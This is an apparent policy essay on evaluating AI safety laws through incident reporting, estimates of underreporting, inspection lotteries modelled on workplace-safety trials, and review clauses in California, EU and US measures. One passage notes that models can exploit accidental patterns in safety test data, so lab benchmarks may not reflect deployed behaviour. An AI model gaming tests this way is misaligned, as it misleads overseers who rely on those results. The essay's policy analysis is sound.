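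All reports should use one machine-readable form. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a report includes the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A researcher would also need the date of discovery, the model version, the cause, the severity, who found the incident, and how many hours agents worked in that period. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would allow the Commerce Department to set formats for reports but not require it to.

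### Outcomes the developer does not control

Frailey avoided relying on firms' reports by counting stolen datasets. The nearest equivalent for AI is counting incidents that outsiders find, such as a break-in that a website's owner notices. California already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents.

Incidents that outsiders discover can also help estimate how many incidents developers fail to report. Suppose developers report 300 incidents in a year, and outsiders independently find 40, of which developers had reported 24, or 60%. If developers reported the same share of all incidents, there were about 500. The next year, developers report 338 incidents, including 36 of another 40 that outsiders find, or 90%. On the same assumption, there were about 375 incidents that year, a quarter fewer than the year before, even though reports rose by an eighth.

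Forty outside discoveries are too few for a firm answer. A study would need about 200 a year to have an 80% chance of detecting this decline. Inspectors could make up the shortfall by staging harmless incidents and checking whether developers report them. Relying on outside discoveries also overstates developers' candour if outsiders mostly notice conspicuous incidents, because developers are more likely to catch those too.

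Government test results are another outcome that developers don't control, provided the regulator keeps the tests secret and runs the same ones each year. But the tests measure how models behave in a laboratory, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that performance on safety benchmarks does not indicate how a model will behave after deployment, partly because models can exploit accidental patterns in the test data. Tests are therefore useful alongside incident counts but a poor substitute for them.

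### Inspections by lottery

Inspected firms usually differ from other firms, often because inspectors choose them for their bad records. The *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), about the federal workplace-safety agency, warns that standard comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate. Choosing by lottery which firms to inspect solves this problem, and workplace-safety regulation shows that governments can do it.

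Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 Californian workplaces randomly chosen for inspection with 409 eligible workplaces that were not chosen. Injury rates fell 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (interval 2.1% to 17.7%), with no sign of harm to jobs or sales. The injury figures came from the workers' compensation system, according to HealthDay's *Workplace Inspections Reduce Job Injuries and Related Costs*, so the result did not depend on what employers told inspectors.

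A larger federal study shows how hard small effects are to detect. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, published by Arnold Ventures, which helped to fund the work, describes a lottery covering 13,251 workplaces. Serious injuries fell by 3% at the chosen workplaces over about four years, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if inspections did nothing. The estimate is conservative, because a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never inspected and a quarter of those not chosen were. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) later estimated from the same programme that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries, or 9%, over five years.

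Kesari proposes running government data-security audits as randomised trials in the same way. With AI, the lottery should choose among a developer's projects as well as among developers. Suppose five developers have 200 internal agent projects between them, with a total of 500 minor incidents a year, and inspectors examine a random 100 of the projects. If inspections cut incidents at those projects by a quarter, the effect would be detectable in about eleven months. Anything else that changed that year, such as a new model or a new state law, would affect inspected and uninspected projects alike. The main weakness is that a developer that learns from one inspection may fix its other projects too. That would be good for safety, but it would make inspections look less effective than they are.

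### Researchers and the review date

Outside researchers need the individual reports, because the agency that runs a programme has an interest in finding that it works. Kesari complains that the FTC publishes only aggregated identity-theft data, without victims' accounts or demographic details. California's law doesn't give researchers access to incident reports either, though it allows officials to share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies.

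The law should also set a date for judging its effect and specify in advance what evidence will be used. Johnson and colleagues set out their planned analysis before they ran it. Without such a plan, supporters and opponents can each pick the measure that suits them. A clause might read: "In the fourth year, an independent body shall compare the rate of confirmed incidents per hour of agent use with the rate in the baseline year, and shall report whether the data were sufficient to detect a 25 percent fall." The reporting requirement would keep legislators from treating an imprecise study as proof that the law failed. A fourth-year review would also suit a mandate that expires after five years, because legislators would have the results before deciding whether to renew it.

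### What current laws and proposals require

The EU's AI Act has the fullest review clause, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 112*. The Commission must report on the Act as a whole by August 2029 and on its enforcement by August 2031. An earlier report, due by August 2028, must cover regulators' resources, fines, technical standards and the number of companies entering the market, all of which describe how the law operates. The clause requires the Commission to consider effects on health and safety only when it proposes amendments, and it doesn't require a comparison with the period before the Act.

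The Commission's first yearly review had the narrower purpose of deciding whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. Most member states saw no need to change the list of banned practices, partly because enforcement had not started and they had little experience to judge by. According to a Portuguese government summary, *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*, the review also treats regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out systems under supervision, as a source of future evidence.

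California's Department of Technology must assess new evidence every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to advise on who counts as a frontier developer and which models the law covers. The yearly incident totals will help measure the law's effect, but counting began after the law took effect, so they include no baseline from before it.

The FRONTIER Act would require yearly reviews of the rules for safety frameworks. Congress's auditors would also report every year on the independent verifiers and their independence from the industry, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Under the one clause in the July text that depends on results, a verifier would lose its licence if the models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That would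 give verifiers a reason to be strict, but it would not measure whether the law works.

Other proposals are vaguer. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy send Congress annual updates, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In the same article, Daniel Ho of Stanford University calls for reports of harmful events alongside testing, so the government can learn as the technology changes. The announcement of the SAFE AI Act outline from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office includes incident reporting but doesn't mention evaluating the law's own effects.

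Researchers have mostly proposed ways to grade laws by their contents. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores national policies on questions such as whether they require incident reporting. It leaves comparing the scores with evidence about implementation to later work, so a country could score well with a law that nobody follows.

### Objections

There are very few firms to study. If a regulator picked two of five developers at random to inspect first, it would have a one in ten chance of picking the two that were going to improve most anyway, which is too high for the usual 5% standard. If it instead started inspecting a different developer each quarter, in random order, there would be 120 possible orders, and the starting dates would match the improvements perfectly by luck less than 1% of the time. Real data would be much messier, so the lottery among projects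 is the more promising design.

Confidentiality is harder to protect with so few companies. Removing a developer's name from a report does little to hide its identity if the report gives the month its model was released. Vetted researchers could instead work with the full records on the regulator's computers, and the regulator could check their results for secrets before publication. The regulator should not be able to block a result because it is unfavourable.

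The most serious objection to phasing in the duties is that people may be hurt while the government gathers evidence. Suppose each of the five developers has four serious incidents a year, and the new duties would prevent one of those four at each developer. Phasing in the duties one developer per quarter, instead of starting with all five at once, would allow two or three extra serious incidents. But an agency that has just hired its first inspectors may have to phase in its visits anyway, and choosing the order by lot would then cause no additional incidents.

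Emergency powers should apply to everyone from the first day, because no study of minor incidents could justify leaving a dangerous model on sale. Legislators also should not wait for proof before passing a law. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) favours "evidence-seeking" measures, and found in February 2025 that governments around the world still had a lot of room to adopt them. A reporting duty is one such measure, and legislatures that wait for better evidence before adopting it will get that evidence later.
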